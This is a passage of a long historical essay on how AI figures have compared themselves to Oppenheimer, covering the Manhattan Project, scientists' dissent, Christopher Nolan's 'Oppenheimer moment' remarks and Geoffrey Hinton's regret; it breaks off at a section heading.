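# The Oppenheimer comparison in artificial intelligence since 2023

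## Oppenheimer and the atomic scientists, 1939 to 1954

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and officials working on artificial intelligence (AI) have compared themselves and one another to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The comparison often includes the other physicists and chemists of the Manhattan Project, the secret US wartime programme that built the bombs between 1942 and 1946, as well as the movement some of them formed to control what they had made. Some speakers use it to warn about scientists losing control of their invention, while others admire the project and want their country to repeat it. Oppenheimer's career can support either use, since he built the bomb, advised using it, campaigned for international control of atomic energy, and lost his place in government after opposing the hydrogen bomb.

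### Fission and the letter to Roosevelt, 1939 to 1940

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus at the end of 1938, and physicists elsewhere heard of it in the first weeks of 1939. A splitting nucleus releases energy. If it also releases enough neutrons to split neighbouring nuclei, the reaction spreads by itself, and a bomb becomes possible in principle.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to the United States, saw the danger earlier than almost anyone and tried to persuade other physicists to keep their fission results secret. The researcher Katja Grace studied his campaign in 2015 and found that it had limited or ambiguous success at best, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. But she thought that it probably helped bring about later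 censorship, and that it made physicists more alert to the applications of their research.

Szilard also went to the government. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Szilard, that warned President Franklin Roosevelt of a possible German atomic bomb. Roosevelt responded with an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which grew into the Manhattan Project, according to Info Nexus' *How the Manhattan Project Built the First Atomic Bomb*. Szilard had tried harder than anyone to slow the spread of the knowledge, and he also helped to start the race to use it, in both cases because he feared a German bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called that fear the main reason American scientists had pushed for the work on such a scale. The quarrels of 1944 and 1945 were about what the scientists owed to others once that fear had passed.

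### Building the bomb, 1942 to 1945

General Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. According to CBS News' *Watch Oppenheimer discuss use of the atomic bomb in 1965 interview*, Oppenheimer, who had taught physics at Berkeley since 1929, became director of the new weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with Groves's support.

Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos was a small part of the Manhattan Project, so using his name to mean the whole project leaves out most of it. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts the project's cost at about $2 billion in 1945 money, a little under 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war. Employment peaked at 125,310 in the middle of 1944, the figure most writers repeat. But workers at the big plants constantly quit or lost their jobs, and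 Wellerstein estimates from the hiring records that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended. Los Alamos and its outposts had a couple of thousand at most. By the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had cost $1.19 billion and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, $390 million. Los Alamos had cost $74 million, less than 4 per cent of the total.

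Oppenheimer's fullest account of what he decided is Oppenheimer and Cahn's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1960), the transcript of an interview with the journalist Robert Cahn. He had a great deal of power inside the laboratory. The first plan for a plutonium bomb was to fire one piece of the metal into another, as in a gun. Then the physicists found that plutonium from the Hanford reactors gave off stray neutrons, which would set off the reaction before the two pieces had properly met. The remaining option was implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes the plutonium so quickly that the stray neutrons hardly matter. Oppenheimer moved much of the laboratory to work on implosion, including chemists whose work on purifying plutonium was no longer needed. He also let the groups talk freely about one another's problems, despite the usual military secrecy, and thought that implosion might never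 have worked otherwise.

Outside the laboratory, Oppenheimer answered to Groves, his only formal channel to the government. When Oppenheimer proposed building uranium bombs by implosion as well, Groves preferred to be "sure and to be fast", and his view prevailed. Oppenheimer gave one notable order alone, after Japan had signalled its surrender, when he ordered back a third plutonium core that was already on its way to the Pacific. He then telephoned Groves, hoping that he had read the general instructions correctly.

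Officials above Oppenheimer made the decision to drop the bomb on Japan. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, created an advisory group on atomic policy, the Interim Committee, with President Harry Truman's approval, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). Oppenheimer sat on its scientific panel with three other physicists, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi. On 1 June the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Oppenheimer told Cahn that "it never was our decision, anyway", and that the committee had made up its mind before it asked the panel and had taken the panel's agreement for granted.

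This recollection, from fifteen years later, is convenient for him, and the American Institute of Physics' *The AIP Oppenheimer interviews* (2026) points out that no tape survives to check the typescript against. The dates partly support him. The panel's written advice on using the bomb came on 16 June, two weeks after the committee had reached its conclusion. But by his own account, the panel had met the committee on 31 May, the day before that conclusion. In Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein also notes that Oppenheimer twice voted for the attack on Hiroshima. He could not order or forbid the attack, but he used what influence he had to support it.

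The first test, which Oppenheimer named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Los Alamos physicists had by then dismissed an early fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they were far from certain that the bomb would work, and their guesses about its power were quite wrong. It exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Oppenheimer told Cahn that a line from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, came to him at the flash: "I am become death the destroyer of worlds." People who quote that memory seldom add another he described, in which he and General Thomas Farrell, Groves's deputy, drove back to base telling each other that there would be no more wars. He said Los Alamos drank to those words for the next month or two.

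### Dissent before Hiroshima, 1944 to 1945

According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once a German bomb looked out of reach. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account*, some forty years later, that his doubts began in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then allies, and thousands of their soldiers were dying every day on the Eastern Front. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, Rotblat asked to go home.

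When Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the security service produced a thick file that purported to show he was a Soviet spy. He could prove that agents had invented conversations in it, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. Hardly any of his colleagues knew that he had left in protest, so his protest had no effect on them.

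Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Some believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how the bomb would be used. His account is one man's impression, and he had reason to judge the rest severely, though he added that he could not promise to act better himself if the situation arose again.

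At the project's Chicago laboratory, a committee of seven under James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, argued against using the bomb without warning. Szilard was a member, and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the committee's report of 11 June 1945. They were concerned with what would follow the war. They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because the basic physics was widely known and Soviet scientists had understood it in 1940. Having more bombs would not protect it either, since a weaker rival might be even more tempted to strike first. In their view, the remaining option was an international agreement, which would require trust. A country that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island,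 before representatives of all the United Nations.

The committee also argued that even if no agreement was possible, the United States would do better to delay its first demonstration while it built up its stock of bombs, because an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The committee thought bombing Japan might be acceptable after a demonstration, and perhaps an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved. It closed by urging the government to treat the question as one of long-range policy "rather than military expediency" (reprinted in Vaynman 2005).

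Oppenheimer's panel gave its advice five days later. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that scientists disagreed. The panel's four members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Oppenheimer signed for all four. The memorandum also recommended that the United States tell Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and invite ideas for cooperation. The government did very little to follow this advice. Truman did say something to Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July, but Oppenheimer called the exchange, as Truman recorded it, "very trivial".

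The other part is a disclaimer, in which Compton and colleagues wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems of atomic power. Franck and colleagues had opened with nearly the same disclaimer, but concluded that they had a duty to speak because they were a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger while everyone else was unaware. The two groups agreed that scientists have little authority in politics, but disagreed about whether knowing something the public does not know creates an obligation. Much of the later argument about AI researchers concerns the same question.

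Szilard made a last attempt with a petition to Truman, dated 17 July, the day after Trinity. He and 69 co-signers at the Chicago laboratory asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published its peace terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender (Szilard 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*). Even then, they wanted the president to weigh his moral responsibilities first. Szilard had sent an earlier version to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a cover letter dated 4 July 1945. He told them that the world condemned Germans for keeping silent about Nazi crimes, and that the scientists would have much less excuse for silence. Oppenheimer forbade the petition's circulation at Los Alamos, according to Jennet Conant (2023) in the magazine Alta. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, according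 to the museum's edition of the text, Szilard's *Szilard Petition* (1945). A second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later.

Conant writes that Oppenheimer was already in the minority and that most of the project's scientists argued for a say in the matter. The 70 signatures on Szilard's petition, all from one laboratory, are far from enough to prove this, and Rotblat remembered most of the scientists as largely indifferent. The archival file that holds the petition also contains two postwar lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", in many cases with the dates their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the documents, suspects that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers.

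### The campaign for international control, 1945 to 1946

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and many did. In the government's own official history of the project, released in August 1945, the physicist Henry Smyth wrote that the bomb raised political and social questions that the people should decide through their representatives (Nuclear Weapon Archive, *General Summary*). Veterans of the project formed a federation to lobby Congress, and Rabinowitch helped to found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In Britain, Rotblat helped to set up an Atomic Scientists Association, which sent a travelling exhibition round the country by train. He had also given up weapons-related physics for medical research, and he later helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

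Oppenheimer went to see Truman and told him, "Mr. President, I feel I have blood on my hands." Truman later said he had replied that the blood was on his own hands and that Oppenheimer should let him worry about it. The remark did not win Truman over. Conant relates that he afterwards called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist".

Oppenheimer's work on policy went better for a while. During the war, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider sharing control of atomic energy, and he had discussed the idea at length with Oppenheimer. According to the historian Richard Rhodes in Atomic Photographers Guild's *Robert Julius Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer guided four fellow consultants in 1946 to a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Nations would hand the technology to an international body, which would control the uranium and hold a monopoly on every dangerous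 activity. The consultants distrusted inspection alone because a mine or plant that serves a power station can also serve a bomb. If no nation had the right to run such facilities, the existence of a national one would itself be a warning.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept the international body but added punishments that no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. Hatz relays two explanations. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) attribute the failure to the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, manoeuvring in Washington and too much secrecy. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American superiority. The explanations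 are compatible, but the first implies that a better draft would have made little difference, while the second leaves open that fairer terms might have helped. Franck's committee had predicted that only a lack of mutual trust could prevent an agreement, which fits either explanation.

### The hydrogen bomb and the hearing, 1949 to 1954

The Soviet test of 1949 started a dispute in Washington over the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to start nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a crash programme. Oppenheimer had known for years that such a bomb might be possible. When he returned from Trinity, he found a report on his desk about the fusion of two forms of hydrogen. He described its results to Cahn as "very favorable—or ominous".

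From 1947 to 1952 Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the army (Laird, 2023, *Oppenheimer's visit to Japan*). In the autumn of 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and Oppenheimer helped to write a statement that called the bomb a "weapon of genocide". Truman ordered the work to go ahead anyway. Oppenheimer gave this advice as the government's senior scientific adviser, and he had no general objection to the United States holding atomic weapons.

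Oppenheimer's enemies brought up his ties to communists from the 1930s, which Groves had known about when he hired him. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing and found Oppenheimer loyal but revoked his security clearance, which ended his career as an adviser. His remark that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet", now a favourite among AI researchers, comes from his testimony there. Conant calls the hearing a kangaroo court. She is not a neutral observer, since her grandfather James Conant had opposed the hydrogen bomb alongside Oppenheimer, but the government has since accepted much of her view. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (Granholm, 2022) announced that the Department of Energy had voided the decision because the process was flawed and broke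 the commission's own rules.

### What Oppenheimer regretted

The popular picture of Oppenheimer as a man who built the bomb and then repented is too simple. It rests mainly on one line from a 1947 lecture, published as Oppenheimer (1948), *Physics in the Contemporary World*: "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose." Time's *Science* presented this as a frank admission of guilt, but the full sentence is more guarded. It begins "In some sort of crude sense", refers to physicists in general, and follows a remark that the weapons "as they were in fact used" had exposed the evil of modern war. Oppenheimer did not say that the physicists should have refused to build the bomb.

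In September 1960 Oppenheimer visited Japan, where a reporter asked how he felt as a man responsible for the bombs. According to *When Oppenheimer Visited Japan*, he answered that the visit had not changed his "sense of anguish" or fully made him regret his "responsibility for the technical success of the enterprise". An American living in Hiroshima invited him to the city. He declined on his hosts' advice and never went, though a local newspaper reported that he would have liked to go quietly, according to Laird.

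A few months before that trip, he had gone further, telling Cahn that if he had known in 1945 what he had since learned about the Japanese government, he would have pressed for a much more explicit warning and tried for a negotiated peace "without the use of the bomb". Daniel (2026) reports in *J. Robert Oppenheimer Oral Histories Still Spark Discussion to This Day* that the American Institute of Physics opened the transcript to the public in April 2026 and that the passage surprised Oppenheimer's biographer Kai Bird. Because the statement depends on information Oppenheimer lacked in 1945, it leaves open whether he thought the choice was wrong given what he knew then. By 1965 he sounded less sure. He told CBS News that he was not confident "that a better course was then open", but he did not think the scientists' consciences "should be entirely easy" after they had left the study of nature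 "to change the course of human history".

Charles Oppenheimer said in 2026 that his grandfather "did not apologize". That matches the public record, but there is one second-hand account of a private apology. Jiji Press' *Oppenheimer Apologized to Hibakusha A-Bomb Survivors* reports that an interpreter, Yoko Teichler, recalled in a 2015 video that two Hiroshima survivors had met Oppenheimer at Princeton in 1964, and that he wept and apologised repeatedly as soon as he saw them. She was describing the meeting about half a century later.

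### Four questions for a comparison

A historical analogy matches the roles and events of a case whose outcome is known to those of a case still under way, then applies a conclusion from the first to the second. Someone might match the physicists of 1945 to the engineers of an AI company, and the bombing of Hiroshima to the release of a dangerous AI model, and conclude that if the engineers wait until after the release to object, nobody will need their consent. Whether that conclusion holds depends on why the Chicago scientists failed. They may have failed because they spoke too late or because they were subordinates in a war, and the first explanation applies to a company today much more easily than the second. There is no sure way to tell from a single case which explanation is right. Scholars whom Hatz reviews make the same complaint, that there was only one Manhattan Project and it cannot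 be rerun.

Hatz nevertheless defends the nuclear analogy. She finds that most scholars use it in ways that do not depend on a close likeness. They use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what failed, or to make bold proposals thinkable because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. This is a fair defence of scholarship, but it helps less with a company head who likens himself to Oppenheimer, because he is making a claim about his own position that depends a good deal on the likeness. Hatz also observes that different authors draw on different moments in nuclear history, from the first warnings to the treaties of the Cold War, so two people can use the same analogy to mean very different things.

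Four questions help to pin down what a given speaker means.

1. Who gets which role? Oppenheimer ran a laboratory under a general's orders. Szilard raised the alarm, Rotblat left, Groves commanded, and Truman decided. A speaker who takes Oppenheimer's part may in fact hold powers closer to those of Groves.
2. Which years does the speaker mean? In 1939 the bomb was a possibility and secrecy was still an option. By June 1945 scientists could argue only about its use, and by 1946 only about its control.
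3. What lesson does the speaker draw? The years from 1942 to 1945 can serve as a model of speed and national purpose, the summer of 1945 as a case for speaking up early, the Baruch Plan as a warning about one-sided offers, and 1954 as a warning about what governments do with advisers they no longer want.
4. What did the speaker then do? Rotblat gave up his post and changed his field. Szilard organised, and lost. Oppenheimer spoke of anguish and sin for the rest of his life without ever disowning the work, so a speaker's regret, taken alone, is a poor guide to what he will do next.

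## Christopher Nolan's film and the phrase "Oppenheimer moment"

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened on 21 July 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nolan based it on *American Prometheus*, the biography by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin, and told most of it from Oppenheimer's point of view. Much of the film's publicity was about AI, although the film itself is not. Nolan told several interviewers that AI researchers were calling the present their "Oppenheimer moment". He used the phrase to mean a time when the makers of a dangerous technology must face their responsibility for it.

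### What Nolan said

The best-known version comes from a panel moderated by Chuck Todd, the host of NBC's *Meet the Press*, after a preview screening in New York. According to GameSpot's *Chris Nolan Talks "Terrifying Possibilities" Of AI*, Nolan sat with Bird, the physicists Carlo Rovelli and Kip Thorne, and Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos. Quartz dates the event to Monday 17 July, but *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer Moment"*, by Weiss, whose outlet attended, dates it to the weekend before.

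Weiss recorded Nolan as saying that the leading researchers he talked to "literally refer to this right now as their 'Oppenheimer Moment'". They were asking what responsibilities scientists have when a new technology may have unintended consequences. Geraghty's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'* has almost the same wording.

Nolan worded the comparison slightly differently elsewhere. He told Fox News that "a lot of the AI researchers" he talked to saw the present as their Oppenheimer moment, then corrected himself to say that they referred to it that way, and added that they were asking what could have been done differently. He told the news agency AFP only that AI researchers "refer to the present moment as an 'Oppenheimer moment'", without mentioning any conversations. Prothom Alo ran that story as *'Oppenheimer' a warning to world on AI, says director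 Nolan*. In August, after the film's release, he again spoke of "a lot of the researchers in AI" on the radio programme *Fresh Air*, according to Michigan Public (2023).

The leading researchers Nolan has met could be three or four people, whereas the unqualified phrase "AI researchers" suggests a whole profession. None of these remarks includes a researcher's name, and Nolan gave none in his longer interviews with WIRED, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and *The Atlantic*.

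There is good evidence that some people in AI were thinking about the atomic bomb. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had talked in May about quoting Oppenheimer, and staff at the AI company Anthropic were reading about the Manhattan Project. But only Nolan's word supports the claim that leading researchers used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" to him. He was promoting a film at the time, and *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology* (Andersen, 2023) reports that after telling an anecdote about the inventor Nikola Tesla, he asked for it to be checked, because film-makers "glibly give all of these facts" and in Hollywood "it's all a sales pitch". He probably did hear something of the kind, but how many people said it, and how senior they were, is unknown.

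### Accountability

Nolan feared that people would pretend to have lost control of AI systems to avoid blame for what the systems did. The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" is usually associated with a different worry, shared by many AI researchers, that people will actually lose control.

At the panel, Geraghty reports, Nolan began by complaining about companies that had spent fifteen years "bandying words like algorithm" without knowing what the word meant, and about people in his own business who did not want to take responsibility for what an algorithm did. He found the same avoidance of responsibility terrifying when applied to AI, because he expected AI systems to enter military infrastructure and eventually to be in charge of nuclear weapons. If people could treat such a system as separate from whoever programmed it and put it to use, he said, "then we're doomed".

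Nolan connected this to the strikes in Hollywood, where the actors' union had just joined the writers, partly over AI. He argued that in both cases, whoever innovates with technology has to stay accountable for it. He told Fox News that AI was a tool, that the film industry had used it for years, and that artists' rights and copyright needed a lot of attention. When Todd asked whether the people in Silicon Valley really understood the implications of AI, Nolan answered, "They say that they do and that's helpful" (Weiss).

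Nolan put the argument most fully in an interview with Streshinsky for the July/August 2023 issue of WIRED. He said the biggest danger of AI was that people would credit it with "godlike characteristics" and so excuse themselves from responsibility. He mentioned a newspaper article that described OpenAI's warnings about its own products as a sales pitch, since calling a product too dangerous to release makes everyone want it. He did think there was a real danger, which he identified as "the abdication of responsibility".

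Oppenheimer's history doesn't fit well with Nolan's fear that people would shift responsibility to a machine. Oppenheimer said that the decision to use the bomb had never belonged to the scientists, which placed responsibility on their superiors, Groves, Stimson and Truman. Nobody in 1945 could claim that the bomb had chosen its own target. The story does show how capable people can take part in something enormous while each regards the decision as someone else's, and this also applies to a company or an army that uses AI.

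### Where Nolan qualified the comparison

Nolan told Streshinsky that the two cases were "not the same", although the bomb was the best analogy he knew for "unthinkingly unleashing a new technology on the world". He had already used that analogy in *Tenet*, his previous film. He also thought the atomic bomb was unlike any other technology that has endangered the world.

Nolan gave two reasons for caution. The first was that the atomic physicists kept telling the government that fission was a fact of nature, which nobody owned or could hide. He thought it would be very hard to say the same of AI, which people design. If he is right, AI developers have less of an excuse than the physicists had, because they cannot say that they merely uncovered something that already existed. But they can still argue that their work makes no difference because someone else would have done it. This replaceability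 argument requires only a few competitors with similar methods, which AI companies have.

His second reason was that a bomb takes a huge industrial effort. He recalled reading that about 500,000 people had worked on the first ones, which agrees with Wellerstein's estimate. He said the scale of the work is why other countries can still easily spot a bomb programme. He did not think any of this reassurance applied to AI. That goes a little too far, since training the most capable models takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, although copying a finished model is much easier.

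Nolan was also unimpressed by technology companies that asked for regulation. He called it "the oldest political trick", arguing that elected officials cannot possibly understand such specialised matters. Oppenheimer had believed that scientists should work out how to control atomic energy after the war, and tried to do so from within the establishment, but "he still got crushed". Nolan concluded that it was "very disingenuous" for today's inventors to say that they need regulating. This doesn't obviously follow, because Oppenheimer's fall shows that governments may punish an adviser who disagrees with them, which is a reason to distrust governments at least as much as inventors.

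AI does not come up in the interview with Nolan that Mecklin (2023) published on 17 July in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans. Nolan said that the film was partly intended to restate "the unique and extraordinary danger of nuclear weapons". He also said that his research had for a while made these weapons seem more ordinary to him, as he compared one type with another and drew "false equivalences" with other kinds of conflict. Although Nolan did not apply that remark to AI, it could be used to argue against the AI comparison.

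Mecklin spoke to Nolan in the middle of May, and the WIRED interview also dates from the spring, soon after that year's TED conference in Vancouver. Nolan therefore made his careful statements before the quotable ones, which came in July, when the film was about to open. Even then he had a reservation, saying at the panel and to AFP that Oppenheimer's story was a cautionary tale and offered no easy answers.

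### The comparison before the film

Quartz credits the American software engineer Alan Cooper with first applying the phrase to AI, though a first use is hard to prove. "The Oppenheimer Moment" was the title of a keynote speech he gave in Australia in February 2018. Cooper meant something milder than Nolan did. He was describing the moment "when you realize that your best intentions were subverted", such as when a programmer who is not racist finds that his algorithms might be. That moment comes after the product is in use, which in Oppenheimer's life would be some time after Hiroshima, whereas the researchers Nolan described still had time to ask what they ought to do.

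In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit known for criticising social media, used the comparison in a widely watched talk about AI. They asked the audience to imagine that it was 1944 and Robert Oppenheimer was calling from a secret project they had never heard of. He told them that the world was about to change, that the change was coming in a dangerous way, and that he needed outside help. The caller stood for people in the AI industry who, Harris and Raskin said, had come to them with their worries. They did not name these people, so the claim has the same weakness as Nolan's.

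Oppenheimer made no such call in 1944, and the following summer he stopped Szilard's petition from circulating at Los Alamos. Szilard would fit the role much better. The rest of the talk was closer to the history. Harris and Raskin argued that a technology that confers power starts a race, and that the race ends in tragedy unless the competitors coordinate. Franck's committee had argued much the same about atomic weapons in June 1945.

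By that spring the comparison was common. Streshinsky writes that she kept hearing people compare the present to the mid-1940s, and that this was why WIRED, which usually covers the future, wanted to interview the director of a historical film. Many speakers on generative AI at the TED conference had mentioned nuclear weapons. The last, a technologist who had grown up in Los Alamos, said that the only way to keep world order was to have better AI weapons. People were therefore already using the bomb's history both as a warning and as an example to follow before the film opened.

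A survey figure from the same period often appears beside the comparison. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Of those who took a side, 36 per cent agreed or weakly agreed that the decisions of an AI or machine-learning system could plausibly lead to a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

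The results cover 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey, those who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5 per cent of everyone who qualified. More than half were from the United States, and the most common way they heard about the survey was Twitter, so the sample may well be skewed. Some respondents found "all-out nuclear war" in the item's wording far too strong and would have agreed to something weaker, so Michael and colleagues thought 36 per cent understates serious concern about harm from AI. Others objected to describing AI systems as making decisions, since people choose the data, the design and the use.

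Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the technology, repeated the figure in April 2023, and the press picked it up from there. Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, described the 36 per cent as experts "warning" that AI decisions could lead to such a catastrophe. The respondents had only agreed that such an outcome was plausible, which is much weaker than warning of it. They never saw the words "nuclear-level catastrophe", which come from a short label that Michael and colleagues used only in their write-up. Large majorities of them also thought that their field had done good and would continue to do so.

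The figure does not support Nolan's claim about what researchers call the present. In the survey item, nuclear war indicates how bad an outcome might be. Someone can think such an outcome plausible without identifying with Oppenheimer, and someone who does identify with him may be thinking of his fame or achievement.

### How the phrase spread

Nolan had reported what other people were saying, but some headlines attributed the claim to him. In Geraghty's headline, Nolan warns that AI "is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'". The headline of the AFP story calls the film a warning to the world about AI, although Nolan had told Mecklin that he did not make films to send a message.

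Quartz also described the researchers as more frightened than Nolan did in his quoted remarks. In those remarks, they look to Oppenheimer for guidance about their responsibilities. Quartz wrote that Nolan had talked to experts who were "petrified" that AI might get out of hand, a word not found in the quoted remarks. It also reported that several tech experts had used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" since Nolan began promoting the film, but its only recent example was the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had used it in June to warn of an alien intelligence more powerful than humans.

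Writers disagreed about which moment in Oppenheimer's life the phrase referred to. AFP's reporter explained it as a reference to the first atomic tests, when some people feared a chain reaction that would destroy the planet. Gardels, in *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI*, used it to mean fear of one's own creation, but he also described a second Oppenheimer moment, when Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954. In June 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told AI scientists in Beijing that controlling advanced AI would take the best minds from around the world, and Gardels worried that anti-Chinese feeling in Washington might do to Altman what anti-communism had done to Oppenheimer. Within days of the film's release, Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, used the phrase in the title of an essay that called for building AI weapons.

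The film could also prompt the comparison without the phrase. Writing in Alta before the release, Jennet Conant compared Altman to Oppenheimer but never mentioned a "moment". She advised Altman and other technology leaders to notice that Oppenheimer went from hero to villain in less than a decade, and how quickly the government dispensed with his advice once it had his invention. Like Gardels, she drew her lesson from the state's treatment of Oppenheimer, which Nolan hardly mentions in his remarks about accountability.

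The quotation was still in use three years later. *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), published by the technology site TechRadar on 31 July 2026, has a headline in which AI researchers call "the present moment" an Oppenheimer moment. The headline uses AFP's wording, which does not mention any conversations, and a reader could easily mistake the 2023 remark for a description of 2026.

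In the autumn of 2023, Nolan accepted an award from the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded, and sparred on stage with Senator Todd Young over AI regulation (Andersen). By 2026 he was president of the Directors Guild of America, the union of film and television directors, and had largely turned his attention to AI's effect on his own trade. *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'* (Lindsay, 2026) reports his complaint that July about AI in film-making. While promoting his next film, *The Odyssey*, he also said that people should question the motives of those pushing AI into the world and not rely on "blind faith that everything's going to be great" (Dawn).

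## Geoffrey Hinton's regret, 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born computer scientist in Toronto, began working in 1972 on neural networks, the mathematical systems that learn from examples and underlie today's AI. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. Nolan never named the researchers who talked to him about Oppenheimer, but Hinton is on record as using Oppenheimer's words about his own work and later abandoning them.

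### From "too sweet" to regret

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote at a Royal Society conference in London. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes his conversation there with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about the danger of machines more intelligent than people. Hinton expected no such machine before 2070. He also thought political systems would use AI "to terrorize people", so Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The reporter, not Hinton, pointed out that this resembled Oppenheimer's words.

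The same article includes a story that Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, used to warn colleagues. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk in irritation, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Hinton's forecast of 2070 also looks too distant now. By December 2024 he thought there was an even chance of AI more intelligent than people within five to twenty years, according to the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024).

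Hinton had changed his mind by the spring of 2023, when he left Google after about a decade. Metz (2023), in the New York Times story *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reported that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work. Much larger systems had led him to believe in 2022 that what went on inside them might be better than what goes on in the brain. Metz wrote that when people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to answer with Oppenheimer's line about things that are "technically sweet", but no longer did.

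Metz also wrote that Hinton had left so that he could speak freely about the risks, and that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned. On Twitter the same day, Hinton objected that the article implied he had left in order to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. Unlike Rotblat, who left Los Alamos because he thought the project was no longer justified, Hinton was 75 and had no complaint about his employer.

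In 2015 Hinton passed over "the usual arguments" and admitted that he was drawn to discovery. In 2023 he did the reverse, dropping the quotation about the attraction of discovery and telling Metz that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The 2015 answer explains why he did the research without trying to justify it, while the 2023 answer is a justification, though by calling it an excuse Hinton suggested that he did not entirely believe it.

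### The half of the sentence that Hinton left out

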